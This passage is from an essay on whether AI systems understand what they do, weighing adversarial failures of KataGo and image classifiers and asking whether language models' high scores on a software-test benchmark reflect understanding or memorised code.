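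The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Since the transformer has the same weakness, the researchers suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions, and so may never learn to judge them.

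### Whether KataGo understands Go

If understanding means reliable performance, whether KataGo understands Go depends on the range of positions considered. It plays better than any person against ordinary opponents, but an opponent who knows about rings can exploit its failure to notice when large rings can be captured, which amateurs easily learn to see. These positions are legal, and a person can bring them about in a game. Few Go teachers would say that a pupil who kept overlooking such captures fully understood capturing.

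Tseng and colleagues go further, saying that such programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, but an earlier measurement by Wang and colleagues makes this doubtful. They compared KataGo's internal activity on a position with a ring and on one where a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th. KataGo's network therefore encodes some difference between a closed ring and a broken one. The error may be in what it infers about the ring's safety, in which case its internal model of Go is wrong in one place rather than missing a part.

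The failed defences are the best evidence that KataGo lacks a grasp of reasons. A person who learns why a ring is in danger can apply the reason to a longer ring, or to one with different stones inside. KataGo trained on many rings and learned to handle those, but it did not consistently handle variants that people find equally easy. More search helps, as one would expect if KataGo could sometimes work out the danger move by move without knowing what to look for.

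Firestone's demand for fair comparisons also applies here. The ring attacker trained for the equivalent of over 2,000 days on one graphics processor, against a fixed version of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Nobody has run a comparable search against a human professional, whose memory would have to be wiped after each game, and it might find human blind spots too. But professionals do not have the weakness that the attacker found in KataGo. An expert can now exploit it without any such search, and people can explain the danger to a beginner.

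KataGo seems to understand a great deal about Go, in the first two senses, while misunderstanding when ring-shaped groups are safe. Understanding doesn't have to be complete, since people can understand arithmetic and still hold a stubborn false belief about probability.

### From failure to lack of understanding

The inference from an adversarial failure to a lack of understanding has three premises:

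1. The system gives a wrong answer to an altered input.
2. The alteration does not change what the right answer is.
3. A system that understood the concept would not have made this error.

The second premise is usually safe for images. Changing the brightness by two levels doesn't turn a bird into a cat, although some large changes used against robust networks do alter what a picture shows. The first premise is more controversial than it looks, because someone has to decide what counts as wrong.

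Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a standard that people choose. For a network trained only for accuracy, a faint pattern that predicts "cat" is as useful as a visible ear, and their relabelling experiments confirmed that some such patterns help with new photographs. In response to this result, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of these features may be real patterns that people cannot perceive, while others may be artefacts, by-products of how networks process images. He holds that we need a theory to tell them apart before we can say whether a network has made a discovery or a mistake. An artefact can also be useful once someone understands its source. Astronomers, for example, use the distortion of starlight by gravity to weigh galaxies.

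The usual reply is that the meaning of a label depends on how people use it. If a network labels a picture "cat" because of a pattern people cannot see, and everyone who looks at the picture disagrees, the network is wrong even if the pattern is real. This reply is right about attacked images. People use "cat" for a kind of animal, and the animal in the photograph is still a bird. The pattern predicted cats in ordinary photographs, but here an attacker added it, so it is no longer evidence of a cat.

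The reply doesn't show that relying on the pattern is always an error. Because people use "cat" for the animal, not a certain look, they accept evidence they cannot see, such as a DNA test. In an unaltered photograph, a faint trace of fur texture could be good evidence. A trace of the camera would be worse evidence, because it isn't a feature of the animal and helps identify cats only as long as cat owners keep using the same cameras. Buckner's question about which patterns are real therefore matters for ordinary images, even if the reply settles it for attacked ones.

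The third premise may fail even when the answer is clearly wrong. Suppose a bank clerk who recognises customers by their signatures accepts a good forgery. The clerk is wrong about who signed, but nobody would conclude that the clerk doesn't know what a customer is. People also mistook spiders for snakes when they saw them for 63 milliseconds, though they know the difference between the two. A single error shows that some part of the process failed, which could be the eyesight, the weight given to one piece of evidence or the concept itself.

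The third premise becomes more plausible when the error persists under good conditions. If a person called a spider a snake in bright light, with unlimited time and after several corrections, we would start to doubt that they had the concept of a spider. KataGo comes close to this case. It still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, and retraining fixed only the variants it was trained on. The evidence for image networks is more mixed. Many contain usable information about shape or about the bird that their answers don't reflect, so an error can come from how the network weighs its evidence. But a network that keeps giving decisive weight to irrelevant evidence at least applies the concept unreliably, which is already a shortcoming on the first meaning of understanding.

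### From high scores to understanding

The opposite inference, from a high test score to understanding, needs the same scrutiny because it assumes that only a system that understands a subject could score so highly. This is often a fair assumption about people, since someone who has not seen the questions in advance has few other ways to pass. But there are many counterexamples among networks, such as the one that learned to classify real photographs from apparently mislabelled pictures. KataGo's record against professionals would also have seemed excellent evidence that it could judge whether a group of stones was safe, yet it sometimes misjudged this.

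A test score measures performance only on cases like those in the test, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change that. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself before anyone discovered its weakness to the ring, and more self-play might have made it stronger without exposing that weakness.

The experiment on software tests by Bekmyradov and colleagues illustrates both inferences. The language models' perfect score on the public program was weak evidence of understanding, because giving them that program's dependency files hardly changed their scores, as if they had already learned the contents. Their low scores on the private program are not clear evidence of a lack of reasoning. Without that program's dependency files, the models invented function names and left out files that the code required, but a skilled programmer who had never seen the program could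 not have known the real names either. Firestone's standard would require a comparison with such a programmer, whereas the human-written tests in the study presumably came from people who knew the code.

People's scores can also be misleading. The participants who guessed AlexNet's labels 74% of the time might seem to have understood how the network classifies images. The later critique suggests that many of them matched a few colours to a short list of words, and that their success largely disappeared when the colours no longer helped. This does not show that they lacked the concepts the labels named, such as the concept of a bagel.
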